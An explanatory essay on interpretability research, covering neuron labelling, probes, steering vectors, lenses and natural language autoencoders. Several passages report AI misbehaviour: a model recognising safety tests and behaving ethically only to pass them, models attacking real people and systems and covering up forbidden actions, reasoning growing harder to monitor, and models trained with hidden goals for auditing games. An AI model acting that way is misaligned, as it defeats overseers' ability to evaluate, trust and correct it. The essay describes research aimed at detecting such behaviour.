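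Cammarata attributes much of the remaining confusion to poor tools and the design of early models. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99–100% of them are easy to interpret when the model has the architectural improvements that later became common, with its size and training data unchanged.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because the two signs may have different meanings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay on his blog, thezvi, reports estimates that about 90% of poles serve a single main purpose, though many also have closely related minor uses. Around 7% combine two related purposes, and the other 2–4% are not yet explained.

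Some readers contrasted the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata had managed to interpret in 2023. Mowshowitz points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one was for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a better comparison. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the same model have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the estimate depends far more on what counts as "one main meaning".

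Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the essay on this point. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but not a significant update on the state of interpretability. He thinks it defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, cites two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

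Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be roughly right, because labeling most neurons doesn't explain most of what the model does. The disagreement about whether neurons have single meanings is harder to settle, because a researcher who can widen a label after seeing each new example can give almost any neuron one meaning. It would be fairer to fix the label first and then measure how well it predicts the neuron's activation on new text. The label "contains the letters iy" would miss "do it yourself", while a broader label might cover that phrase but also predict activation where there is none. Cammarata had announced a more detailed technical companion paper but had not published it when these critics replied.

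The offshoots could matter in the loan example. Suppose a neuron first detects "good faith", as in a contract, and later also responds to "faith community". By Cammarata's standard it might have one main job, but an auditor would still need to know which meaning had activated it on this application.

### Why readable neurons are not yet a readable circuit

Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that neurons act in combination, so making sense of each one does not guarantee a complete picture. Suppose one neuron has an activation $n_1$ of 1 when an application mentions religion, and another has an activation $n_2$ of 1 when the applicant has recently changed jobs. A third neuron, in a later layer, computes

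$$n_3 = \max(0,\; n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

and adds $4n_3$ to the preference for "reject". All three might have accurate labels, such as "religion", "new job" and "unreliable applicant". None of the labels reveals that religion counts against applicants who have changed jobs and makes no difference to anyone else. To discover that, someone has to read the connections. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and most combinations of interest could involve more than two.

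Cammarata expects this to get easier as more neurons are labelled, because each explanation has to fit the ones around it, as in a crossword. He also thinks that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He calls it "highly speculative" that studying neurons directly might be most of what researchers need. The evidence so far on connections between neurons is less encouraging. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to connect 1,000 neurons for subject–verb agreement, although many of the neurons made sense.

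Neurons are also only part of a transformer. A list of neuron labels doesn't show why an attention head attended to the sentence about religion and carried its information to the end of the application. Dan Balsam, chief technology officer of Goodfire, which published the essay, predicts in Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that no single tool will be enough. He regards MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects researchers to use other tools for the residual stream and to break attention into components of its weights.

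### Two large teams change course

The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain entire models. Google DeepMind's team, which announced its change in December 2025, now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a task where it can measure progress, and starts with the simplest method that might work, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. It develops more complex methods only if those fail.

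Much of the reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), on which it spent most of 2024. The team had made SAEs more accurate at rebuilding a model's activations with a given number of active features, but it couldn't tell how much this helped in practice. It learned more when it tried to use them. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would generalize better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, and this was mostly false. The team still considers SAEs good for finding things that nobody thought to look for. When researchers know what they are looking for, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose.

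The post also names obstacles that apply more directly to circuits. SAE reconstruction error shows no sign of going away, and when researchers ablate one component, others compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. The team still describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and wants to judge it by how well it does on practical tasks.

At Anthropic, the change was more gradual. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December 2026 that the team had mainly pursued the long-term goal of decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

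Two of Lindsey's reasons bear on checking decisions. First, reading a model's output and written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Second, models have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation. Lindsey mentions attacks on real people and computer systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

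Evidence from inside the model is more valuable for these reasons, but circuits are not necessarily the best way to get it. Both teams now choose methods by how soon each one can help.

### The case for continuing

Some researchers think this emphasis on quick results will delay the most important discoveries. On the Alignment Forum, where Google DeepMind's team also published its post as *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one commenter argued that nobody can predict the use of a major scientific breakthrough in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained how their theories would change the world before developing them. Another replied that most progress comes from gradual improvements, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody ever fully understands intelligence.

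Another critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the comparison is unfair to methods that aim at understanding. Interpretability research takes extra effort, but it has to compete on the same scores as methods that ignore a model's internals. Work then survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. This could matter to the loan applicant, because a classifier may flag unfair refusals very accurately and still give her no reason for her own refusal.

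Google DeepMind's team has a partial answer, since a practical task can also test understanding. In one kind of auditing game, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who don't know the goal try to find it. A method that explains models well should help them. But investigators can win by finding the goal by any means, even without a faithful account of how the model works.

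Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged sparse model on a single narrow area, such as deception, which would limit the resources needed to continue. Cammarata instead recommends trying to understand the whole network. He expects this may be easier than understanding only the part people care about, because a behaviour like deception may consist of smaller pieces whose meaning depends on other parts of the network. If he is right, a narrow sparse model might leave out those parts and misrepresent the behaviour.

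### Probes and steering vectors

The methods developers use for particular misbehaviour are mostly simpler than circuits. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains one such method, the linear probe, with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher shows the model many texts about cats and averages its activations to get a direction, say (0.8, 0, 0.35). To score a new text, the researcher multiplies its activations by the direction entry by entry and adds the products. A text with activations of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.86, while one with (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08 and is less likely to be about cats. Real probes usually learn the direction from labelled examples of both kinds of text.

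A probe takes little enough compute to run on every output of a model. But a probe for religion would respond to any application that mentions religion, even if the model ignored it. The probe detects only that the information is present, so someone still has to test whether the model used it.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding such a direction to its activations or subtracting it. Google DeepMind's team gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In these tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers ran the model on two contrasting prompts to obtain activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and used the difference as a direction for the awareness of being tested. They then subtracted a multiple of it from the model's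 activations:

$$h \leftarrow h - c\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

With this steering, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Steering with SAE features did no better than using this one pair of prompts, despite years of work on SAE features. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the case influenced his thinking.

The method worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 even though the researchers had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside the model. It helped them test the model but did not explain any single action. Steering can also have side effects. Google DeepMind's team warns that the hard part is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer detecting the test. A model that becomes less careful in general might also misbehave more often.

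### Reading words from the middle layers

The Jacobian lens, a method from Anthropic, is meant to reveal which concepts a model represents before it answers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one list changes when each number in another changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one fixed linear map for each layer. Applying the map to that layer's activations gives a list of words. If the model were working out the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good lens might show "Texas" in a middle layer, although the word never appears in the answer.

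The average can be poor when a few positions have very noisy rates. Suppose that 90 positions give a rate of 1 and another 10 give −19. The average is (90 − 190)/100 = −1, so the lens has the wrong sign even though nine positions in ten agree. In its *Circuits Updates* of October 2026, Anthropic describes a new version, the J++ lens, which first sorts the activations in each layer into clusters. It fits a separate Jacobian $J_k$ to each cluster and combines them with learned weights $w_k$:

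$$J^{++} = \sum_k w_k\,J_k$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor results. If the 10 noisy positions formed one cluster, its weight would be close to zero and the combined rate would be close to 1. The J++ lens also changes the backward pass used to compute the Jacobians and filters out irrelevant words. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

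Anthropic asks readers to treat this result like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. The lens applies the same map to every input, so it may miss a concept that the model uses in an unusual way on one application. Like a probe, it describes what a layer contains. If it showed "religion" shortly before a refusal, the auditor would have a good reason to test the sentence about religion, but the lens would not show the path from that sentence to the output.

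### Translating activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give longer descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two language models. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector $h$ from the model under study and writes a text $z$ about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for a small average error:

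$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - \text{AR}(z)\big\|^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. If the text omits something important about the vector, the reconstructor can't recover it, so the verbalizer learns to include it. The principle is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, with a few paragraphs of English in place of a short list of features.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. Before the main training, they practise on summaries: the verbalizer learns to turn an activation into a summary of the preceding text, and the reconstructor learns to go back from the summary to the activation. The researchers measure the final quality by the share of variance explained:

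$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The value is about 0.3–0.4 after the practice on summaries and 0.6–0.8 for the finished NLAs. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always output $\bar{h}$.

This training doesn't require the text to be true, and sometimes it isn't. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens, so they look for repeated themes and don't rely on single details. This would be a serious limitation for the loan auditor. An NLA might report that the model was considering the applicant's church membership when she had mentioned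 a choir, and whether the refusal was acceptable would depend on that detail.

To test whether the explanations are related to the model's behaviour, the researchers edited one. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse", then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activations made it end the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The result connects the explanation to the output in this case, but doesn't confirm every statement in the explanation.

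The strongest evidence for NLAs comes from an auditing game in which an AI agent had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Agents with access to an NLA found the root cause more often than agents with the comparison methods. Earlier agents had needed to see the training data that caused the problem, but agents with an NLA could succeed without it. The game tests the entire investigation, so it is more relevant to practice than a reconstruction score. But the model had one planted fault, and the agent knew there was something to find.

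*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and that the verbalizer may invent the thoughts an investigator is looking for. An attribution graph does better on the first objection because every edge has a number that comes from the replacement model's weights. But an NLA can be applied to a long conversation without anyone drawing and labeling millions of edges.

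### Why a model answered in Russian

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, including to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes answered in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish when the user had written entirely in English. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian, so an investigator might have thought the word caused the switch.

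The NLA explanations instead suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was a Russian speaker writing in a second language. They referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" left the answer in Russian. In five conversations, each with a different language, the explanations mentioned the language well before the model began to write in it.

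This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for a cause in the training data. They found faulty examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. A model trained on these would learn that some English messages call for an answer in another language, and it would have to guess which language from whatever clues remained.

The NLA gave the investigators a lead, but the faulty data and the experiment with "champagne" are stronger evidence, and neither depends on the NLA being right. Someone who had searched the data for mismatched languages could have found the fault without looking inside the model, though perhaps later. Circuits had a smaller role, as one of several ways that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what the NLAs suggested across their case studies. They used attribution graphs alongside steering and inspection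 of the training data.

This work now regularly includes investigations of more serious behaviour. Lindsey names several cybersecurity incidents, including one during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of 9 October 2026 on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context led to the decision. Investigators can often test the effect of the context by changing it and rerunning the model. The model's thinking is harder to check, because an agent may have taken hundreds of steps before the harmful one and a rerun may never reach the same point.
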